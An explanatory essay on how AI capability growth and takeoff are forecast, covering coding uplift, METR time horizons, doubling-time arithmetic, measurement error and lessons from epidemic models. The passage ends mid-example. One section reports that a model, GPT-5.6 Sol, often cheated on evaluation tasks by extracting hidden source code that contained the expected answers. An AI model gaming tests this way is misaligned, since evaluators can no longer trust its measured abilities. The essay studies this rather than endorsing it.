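# How far ahead AI capability growth and takeoff can be forecast, and how such forecasts should be stated

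## What an AI capability forecast is made of

An AI capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do at some future time, or of when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Some forecasters fit a curve to past measurements and extend it. Some simulate how AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. Others ask experts for estimates and combine the answers.

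A forecast's lead time is the time between the day it is made and the moment it describes. A forecast made in August 2026 about May 2028 has a lead time of 21 months. Errors tend to grow with lead time, and at some point the forecast does no better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing will change. The lead time at which this happens is the forecast's predictive limit.

### A worked example

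In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast simple enough to work through by hand. It starts with a measure of capability called coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, and 2x means engineers finish their work in half the time.

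Nobody can measure this number directly, so Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, settled on a present value of 2x after weighing conflicting sources. A study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey inside the AI company Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. One researcher privately estimated 1.7x for AI research work as a whole.

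The group assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, grows exponentially, so its doubling time describes the whole growth curve. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months, at which the quantity grows a little more than fivefold in a year.

The forecast also needs a threshold that stands for a milestone. Here the milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can do all the coding work of a leading AI project. The group's test is whether the company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo guessed that this corresponds to an uplift of 20x. The date follows by arithmetic:

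months to milestone = doubling time × log₂[(threshold uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

= 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counted from mid-August 2026, that is May 2028.

The choice of measure determines which of these inputs is hard to get. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Its present value is easier to measure than that of uplift, but its threshold is less clear. The AI Futures Project found it unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier, so a benchmark score can overstate how well a system does real work.

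Forecasters also choose what to put on the horizontal axis. The example above uses calendar time. The AI Futures Project's revenue method plots the leading AI developer's annual revenue against the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on that index, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. If the index slowed to half that pace, this method would predict that a tenfold rise in revenue takes about two years, while extrapolating the past revenue trend over calendar time would still predict about one.

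Small changes in the wording of a milestone can affect a forecast more than all of this. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation would be automatable, they did not put the chance at 50% until 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

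### Noise, parameters and models

May 2028 is a single date, and several kinds of ignorance lie behind it.

Noise is scatter in the measurements. A different sample of engineers, or the same engineers in a different week, would have reported a somewhat different uplift. If the present value were 1.8x or 2.2x, the example would give 23 or 20 months instead of 21. Taking more measurements reduces noise but not bias, and Anthropic's employees may well overrate the help they get. The AI Futures Project points out that a steady bias would affect the doubling time less than the level, because if everyone always exaggerated by the same proportion, the estimated growth rate would still be correct.

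Parameter uncertainty comes from not knowing the exact numbers that go into the formula, and it affects the forecast date more when the threshold is further away. The path from 2x to 20x takes about 4.25 doublings, so each month of error in the doubling time moves the date by more than four months. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from the Anthropic surveys after correcting for one unusually strong model, gives November 2027, while seven months would give early 2029. Raising the threshold from 20x to 32x, the value in the group's fuller model, adds less than four months. Statisticians call a model's parameters practically identifiable if the available data narrow them enough to be useful.

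Model uncertainty is uncertainty about which formula to use, and exponential growth is only one option. Logistic growth is almost exponential at first, then levels off at a ceiling, forming an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. It stops accelerating at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. The table applies these curves to uplift minus 1, starting from 2x uplift with nearly the same initial growth rate.

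| Growth curve | Uplift after 5 months | Months until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 5 months | 3.00x | 21 |
| Hyperbolic, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 3.00x | 18 |
| Logistic, uplift levelling off at 31x | 2.98x | 27 |
| Logistic, uplift levelling off at 16x | 2.96x | never |

After five months the curves differ by about 1%, far less than the surveys differ from each other. But one curve never reaches the milestone, and the hyperbolic one reaches infinity after 50 months. More measurements from the same early period would make the estimate of the doubling time more precise but do little to show which curve is right.

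Forecasters usually handle model uncertainty by judgement. Brendan Halstead, a modeller at the AI Futures Project, had a model that gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for factors nobody had thought of. Forecasters can also combine the results of several models, as the group does with its methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon. These methods gave similar dates, but the agreement is only mildly reassuring because the same people chose the inputs to all of them, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

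### From a date to a distribution

To express uncertainty about the date, a forecaster gives each input a range instead of a single value. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the forecaster then runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges, and the resulting dates form a probability distribution.

Such a distribution can be summarized by more than one date. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, with the remaining 49% spread thinly over later years and "never". The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the first year by the end of which the milestone has at least a 50% chance of having arrived, is 2030. Although 2028 is the most likely year, the forecaster still sees a 70% chance that the milestone won't have arrived by the end of it.

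A median-parameter run is the model's output when every parameter is set to its median, and it can differ from the median of the model's output distribution. For example, a toy model might calculate the waiting time as the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings. If the doubling time is 4, 5 or 10 months and the number of doublings is 3, 4 or 8, all equally likely, the median-parameter run gives 5 × 4 = 20 months, but the median of the nine possible products is 30 months. Real forecasts can show this gap too. One extrapolation in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allowed for parameter uncertainty.

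The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. In the example with the mode of 2028, the chance of arrival in 2029 is 12% as seen from today. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, 70% of the original probability is left, so the hazard rate for 2029 is 12 ÷ 70, or about 17%.

One outcome can rarely prove a distribution right or wrong, so graders look at many. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 30% of the events they gave a 30% chance should happen. A proper scoring rule grades probabilities so that forecasters expect the best score when they state what they believe.

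### Growth, arrival and takeoff

The word "timelines" covers several different forecasts. The newsletter writer thezvi lists several meanings in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the time until a system with particular capabilities exists, the time until AI affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Such lists involve separate questions about how fast a measured capability grows, when a milestone arrives, and how fast things move afterwards.

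A growth forecast predicts how fast a capability will improve, and it needs no milestone. For example, anyone with a good measure of coding uplift can check the forecast "coding uplift minus 1 will double in five months" when the five months are over. An arrival forecast predicts when a capability will reach a threshold, so two people who agree exactly about growth can still disagree about the date if one of them sets a higher threshold.

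Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at AI research to far beyond it, and its speed is measured by how long that takes. An arrival date gives little information about takeoff speed, because a company with an Automated Coder may still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running, and on a limited supply of chips to run them. The AI Futures Project therefore tracks a further milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 the group changed its model to account for the training that a new software improvement needs before it takes effect. This lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff, but the group's forecast arrival dates still moved slightly earlier.

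When AI will reach a given milestone and how fast takeoff will be are separate but connected questions. If AI speeds up AI research before the milestone, that feedback accelerates capability growth and brings the arrival date forward, and the same feedback later drives takeoff.

### Two forecasts decades apart

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI able to do most human intellectual work, will exist before 2100. The median date, assuming it does, was 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project put the chance of an AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, and thought a Superhuman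 AI Researcher likely during 2027.

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's AGI must be on sale, cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A majority of the panel must also agree that it exists. The AI Futures Project requires greater ability, better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, but a system that its developer never released could qualify.

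The conditions also differ. The November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while the panel's question has no such condition and so includes the chance that governments or companies hold AI back. Such conditions are easy to lose track of. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documents implied that its dates allowed for non-technical delays, while some of its forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

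The forecasts also rest on evidence from different months, and forecast dates can change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group had published its model. The November forecast relies most on a METR report of 5 November, which found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August distributions had assigned less than 4% probability to a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

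Outsiders cannot check the METR finding in full because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Readers also infer different dates from the same report. For example, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The two forecasts call for different plans. Based on their forecast, Lifland and colleagues conclude that pausing or slowing frontier development is urgent, because companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe by 2027. A median of 2050 would leave time to train researchers, write laws and test them. In thezvi's view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case 2027 passes without it.

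## How measurement error turns into years of uncertainty

Many forecasts that put highly capable AI only a few years away extend the trend in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Errors in the latest time horizon, the doubling time and the threshold move the forecast date by different amounts.

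### From test results to a time horizon

Most of the published figures come from a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times hired professionals on most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean (an average on a logarithmic scale) of the times for successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timing, it usually uses an expert's estimate. The professionals are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

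Each AI model attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits this formula:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the AI model succeeds at a task, and t is the time the task takes a human. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The fit gives each AI model its own h and β. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer.

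Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an h of about 12 hours, and a β of about 0.6 roughly reproduces its results. With those values, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on a 70-minute task and a 20% chance on a 120-hour task, although the suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

To get a confidence interval, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the tasks and attempts. The intervals are wide partly because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. GPT-5, with a measured time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

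### What METR found when it checked its assumptions

Until 3 March 2026, the fitting procedure penalized large values of β. This technique, called regularization, is meant to keep noise from distorting a fit, but here it made every curve too shallow. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and tended to raise those of weak models. The mistake had therefore made growth look slightly faster than it was.

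Later that month METR published an analysis of its other assumptions, much of it using Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the task suite. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, its estimated 50% time horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. The logistic formula gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a very easy task, so even a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower. The curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length, beyond most of the data.

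Other reasonable ways of relating success to task length gave estimates for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR tested how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best method used the same slope for all AI models, and it gave Opus 4.6 a lower 50% time horizon than the standard method did.

A handful of tasks can change the estimate as much as the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Without the public tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at this type of problem, and the suite has few other long tasks to offset this strength.

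The human times are noisy too. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are likely to be overestimates, because some may rank that high only through error. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, recorded how the time horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the true time horizon for Opus 4.6 is 25–40% lower than measured, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

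Most of these alternatives stayed inside the existing confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of statistics. An earlier revision of the suite supports this. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, and its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

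### Measurements near the limit of the suite

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. As models succeed at more of the long tasks, fewer failures remain to show where their limit lies. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

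Cheating made the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hard to measure in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of these numbers robust.

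On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results from METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Both articles are second-hand and neither gives a confidence interval, so the work-week figure is harder to assess than the earlier ones.

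### From a wrong number to a wrong date

The calculation is the same as the one for coding uplift, except that time horizons start from zero, so there is no 1 to subtract:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present time horizon)

Suppose the present time horizon is 12 hours and the threshold is 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. Reaching the threshold takes a 167-fold increase, or 7.4 doublings. METR's January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would reach the threshold 4.0, 2.6 or 1.8 years after the release of Opus 4.6, which means early 2030, autumn 2028 or late 2027.

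If the present value is wrong by a factor of k, the forecast date moves by log₂(k) doubling times, however distant the threshold is. The table converts the errors described above into months.

| Source of error in the present value | Factor | Doublings | Months, doubling in 89 days | Months, doubling in 131 days | Months, doubling in 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularization mistake, at most | 1.25 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
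| Choice of success curve, Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Private tasks only, Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Typical confidence interval, one direction | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Treatment of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 or more | 4.6 | 13 | 20 | 29 |

Except for the last row, these amounts are small for a forecast that reaches several years ahead. The trend doubles every few months, so an error of a factor of two in the measured level moves the forecast date by only a few months.

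An error in the doubling time, by contrast, adds up with every doubling. At 196 days per doubling rather than 89, going from 12 to 24 hours takes three and a half months longer, and going from 12 to 2,000 hours takes more than two years longer. Even with the starting year fixed at 2023, METR's confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, which puts the 2,000-hour threshold between 2.2 and 3.3 years away. At about five doublings, this uncertainty adds as much to the spread of dates as an uncertainty of a factor of two each way in the present value, and beyond that it adds more.

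The two kinds of error can also come from the same mistake. Imagine that the measured time horizon rose from 45 minutes to 12 hours in a year, which is four doublings of three months each. At that pace it would reach 2,000 hours in 22 months. If the latest value should have been 6 hours, the year contained only three doublings of four months each, and 8.4 doublings remain instead of 7.4, so the wait is 34 months. Halving one measurement delays the date by almost a year, compared with three months if the doubling time had stayed the same. A trend fitted to many AI models is less sensitive to one wrong measurement than this, but a trend fitted to a short recent period has fewer models to draw on.

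When METR revised its tasks, its estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. For a threshold 7.4 doublings away, this change brings the forecast date forward by more than eight months, even though the AI systems had not changed.

### The choice of threshold

The threshold can matter as much as the doubling time, and nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The next table shows how many years it would take to reach different thresholds from a time horizon of 12 hours.

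| Threshold | Doublings | Years, doubling in 89 days | Years, doubling in 131 days | Years, doubling in 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work week, 40 hours | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Work month, 167 hours | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Work year, 2,000 hours | 7.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Ten work years, 20,000 hours | 10.7 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.7 |

The work-week figure Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra came a little over nine months (about 0.8 years) after the release of Opus 4.6, which falls between the middle and right-hand columns. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks by then. If the time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a work year 20 months later, in summer 2028.

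These thresholds all allow the AI to fail half the time. For a company that wants 80% reliability, Opus 4.6's time horizon is about 70 minutes instead of 12 hours, a tenfold difference, or 3.3 doublings. METR finds that the 50% and 80% time horizons follow very similar trends. If that continues, requiring 80% reliability delays each threshold by ten months to almost two years.

The kind of work matters at least as much. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and computer use, with less robust data for many of them. Time horizons again grew roughly exponentially, but their levels differed. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and each order of magnitude takes another 3.3 doublings.

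Company data give a more direct comparison with AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work at roughly two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's new suite. The gap is around four doublings, which would take about a year at 89 days per doubling and just over two years at 196. Success rates also varied widely by task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

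A forecaster could correct for this gap once and keep the trend if real work and benchmarks improved at the same pace, but Naam argues that the gap is growing. He finds that the time horizon at 80% reliability on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, real work also has a longer doubling time than the benchmarks, and the error in a forecast date grows the further ahead the forecast looks. Four months of data from one company are weak evidence for a growth rate, but they cover the kind of work that takeoff forecasts depend on.

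### Capability has no natural unit

Doubling is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero and equal steps, such as length. Exam marks don't measure ability on such a scale, since a pupil with 60 marks is not 50% better at mathematics than one with 40. AI benchmarks have the same problem. A higher score usually indicates a better model, but the size of the difference depends on the questions. Stretching or compressing the scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, or the reverse, without changing the order of the models, so whether AI capability appears to grow exponentially depends partly on the scale.

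Time horizons avoid some of this difficulty because hours do have a true zero and equal steps. It is meaningful to say that a model's time horizon doubled, though it is less clear that the model became twice as capable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in METR's January 2026 figures, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that improvement was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it was a little over one doubling, compared with more than six between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, which seems closer to how people would describe the improvement. This may be because the time a person needs multiplies as a task gets steadily harder, in which case steady improvement in an AI would show up as exponential growth in its time horizon.

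The same multiple of human time can also mean different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and that the relationship is close to a straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the easier range between late 2023, when a version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes. Some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 may be due to how little difficulty rises in that range.

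The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a formula much like METR's. It gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and treats the expected score as σ(α(C − D)). Because this puts many benchmarks on one scale, the index can keep measuring models after they saturate any single benchmark. The scale has no true zero, so a model at 160 is not twice as capable as one at 80. Its steps are equal only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in position and steepness, which is not guaranteed. Since 2024, the index has risen in roughly a straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially, doubling for every four or five points on the index. The two trends may reflect the same progress on different scales.

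This affects claims about acceleration more than claims about particular tasks. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures, including its own index, sped up in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. It warns that the acceleration may be weaker for tasks whose answers are hard to check. The measures may share a distortion, because both the index and METR's suite combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones. If the newer tests separate models more sharply, steady progress will look like a speed-up in both.

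METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the same weakness in its finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the confidence interval as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The finding measures progress in points on the Epoch index, so "twice as fast" holds only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

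This objection applies less to forecasts of when an AI will succeed at half of all 40-hour tasks in a given suite. Converting to another scale moves the threshold along with the curve, so the date stays the same. But the conversion has to be known up to the threshold. Fithian's relationship is close to a straight line for the longer tasks in his data, and the longest task in METR's suite at the time took about 30 hours. A work year is more than 60 times as long, and the suite includes no measurement of how much harder such a task would be for an AI.

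## Why early data cannot locate the turning point: lessons from epidemic models

Estimates of when AI will manage tasks that take a person a year assume that time horizons keep doubling at the same pace until then. If growth has a ceiling, it must slow at some point, but even precise early measurements contain very little information about when. Epidemiologists have studied this problem most thoroughly, because governments want to know, while cases are still rising, when an outbreak will peak.

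### How late a logistic curve departs from an exponential

Logistic growth follows the equation

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

Here y is the growing quantity, r is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The bracket is almost 1 while y is tiny compared with K and shrinks towards zero as y approaches K, which produces the S-shape. The solution is

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the inflection point, at which y has reached half of K.

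Suppose a forecaster sees only the early part of this curve and continues it as an exponential, K · e^(r(t − t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1 + e^(r(t − t₀)), which equals 1 ÷ (1 − y/K). This ratio depends only on y/K, the fraction of the ceiling reached so far. The logistic's doubling time at any moment is longer than its initial doubling time by the same factor. The table shows this for a quantity that initially doubles every 100 days.

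| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Exponential exceeds logistic by | Current doubling time | Time left until the inflection point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 101 days | 663 days |
| 5% | 5% | 105 days | 425 days |
| 10% | 11% | 111 days | 317 days |
| 25% | 33% | 133 days | 158 days |
| 50% | 100% | 200 days | 0 |

The exponential and logistic curves differ by 5% at a twentieth of the ceiling, more than a year before the inflection point. They don't differ by a factor of two until the inflection point. METR's confidence interval for a single AI model often extends a factor of two in each direction, so even then one measurement could hardly distinguish the curves. Measuring many models would remove only part of the error.

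The height of the ceiling has little effect on the date of the inflection point. Starting from a small value y₀, a logistic curve with ceiling K and early growth rate r reaches its inflection point after about ln(K/y₀) ÷ r. A ceiling a thousand times higher adds ln(1,000) ÷ r, or about ten doublings, which take 3.6 years at METR's doubling time of 131 days. A forecaster who knew that growth was logistic, but knew the ceiling only to within a factor of a thousand, could place the inflection point within 3.6 years, though the eventual level would remain uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

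### The damping term

Three perfectly accurate measurements would determine r, K and t₀ if the process were known to be logistic. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in the essay *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that better data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows in advance whether a real process follows the logistic equation. Many other S-shaped curves begin in the same way.

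Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, develop the argument from a more general equation:

dy/dt = r · H(y) · y

H, the damping term, starts at 1 when y is close to zero and falls to zero at the ceiling. In the logistic equation, H is 1 − y/K, a straight line. For a disease, this means that when half the population has caught it, half of an infected person's contacts can no longer catch it, so each infected person spreads the disease half as fast. The straight line is correct only if everyone has the same number of contacts, picks them at random and behaves in the same way throughout.

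Early data give a fairly good estimate of r. But the ceiling is the level of y at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is the level at which H(y) · y is largest. Both depend on the shape of H at levels that y has not yet reached.

In the paper's simplest example, H stays at 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, and then falls in a straight line to zero. Growth is purely exponential up to that point, so curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical while y is below 0.5. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period could not distinguish them.

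Real processes can come close to this. Studies of how technologies spread often divide users into groups, from innovators and early adopters to laggards. If the groups behave differently, data from the innovators contain no information about how many of the others will follow. Sandberg and colleagues simulated the same effect with two outbreaks, each in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the outbreaks, yet the case curves were the same for 18 days and then diverged strongly.

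Software will still fit a logistic curve to such data and report a ceiling. According to Sandberg and colleagues, these fits tend to put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. In one of their simulated outbreaks, the estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date until the outbreak reached its actual inflection point. They therefore suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think damping is strong from the beginning, in which case it is an upper bound. The same caution applies to a logistic curve fitted to METR's time horizons if its inflection point falls close to the present.

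In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Other forecasters have since repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak, but production kept rising, even though oil is finite and the data are good. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict that COVID-19 would peak in late October 2020, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the number of cases was at least ten times that total.

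Knowledge from outside the data can help. In a test by Sandberg and colleagues, five noisy measurements from before the inflection point gave an average estimate of 0.88 for a ceiling whose true value was 1. When the growth rate was known, the average was 1.04. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method assumed at the start that all ceilings between 0 and 2 were equally likely, and the middle of that range is the true value. The individual estimates also varied more when the growth rate was known.

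### Contagion models

Epidemic models derive the damping from a mechanism. The best known is the SIR model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered or dead (R). With each group as a share of the population, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI, dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is how fast infected people pass the disease on, and γ is the rate at which they stop being infectious. Their ratio β/γ is the basic reproductive number R₀, the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. New infections use up susceptible people, and the number of infected people peaks when the susceptible fraction S has fallen to 1/R₀.

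At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − γ, so early case counts show the difference between the two rates much better than their ratio, R₀. For example, an outbreak with β = 0.21 and γ = 0.07 per day has an R₀ of 3, and one with β = 0.28 and γ = 0.14 has an R₀ of 2. Both grow at first by 0.14 per day, but the first peaks when 67% of the population has caught the disease and the second when 50% has.

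In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an outbreak with an R₀ of 3 in a population of 10 million. They added random errors to the daily number of new infections and fitted the SIR model, repeating this 1,000 times. The estimates of R₀ ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data continued until more than half the population had been infected. Almost all the fitted pairs of β and γ had nearly the same value of β − γ. The added errors were large, at about 32,000 cases a day, which is more than the true number of daily infections for the first 80 days. Smaller errors would narrow the range, but β and γ would remain the hardest parameters to separate.

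Weaknesses of this kind can affect decisions. In the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014, some people caught the disease from the bodies of the dead, often at funerals. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (Weitz and Dushoff, 2014) showed that models with very different amounts of such transmission fitted the early case data from Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone equally well. But the models gave different estimates of the effect of safer burials, which health authorities needed to know.

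The marketing scholar Frank Bass carried the idea of contagion over to new products in 1969. In his model, some people buy a product on their own initiative, and others because earlier buyers influence them:

dy/dt = (p + q · y/K) · (K − y)

Here y is the number of people who have adopted the product, K is the number who ever will, p is the strength of independent adoption and q that of imitation. If p is zero, this is the logistic equation with r = q. As with the logistic curve, early adoption data provide little information about K. The model could forecast how many companies will use an AI system, but not how capable the system will become.

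### Spain in March 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of these ideas under pressure. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, added a fourth group to the SIR model for susceptible people in confinement, who cannot catch the disease. Susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. (These are not the p and q of the Bass model.) After a while, a share p/(p + q) of the susceptible population remains exposed, so the reproductive number falls from R₀ to

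R₀ · p/(p + q)

If the reproduction number falls below 1, the number of infected people peaks and declines. If it falls but stays above 1, cases keep growing exponentially at a lower rate until too few people are left to infect. The curve of cases bends in both situations, so a slowdown alone does not prove that a peak is coming.

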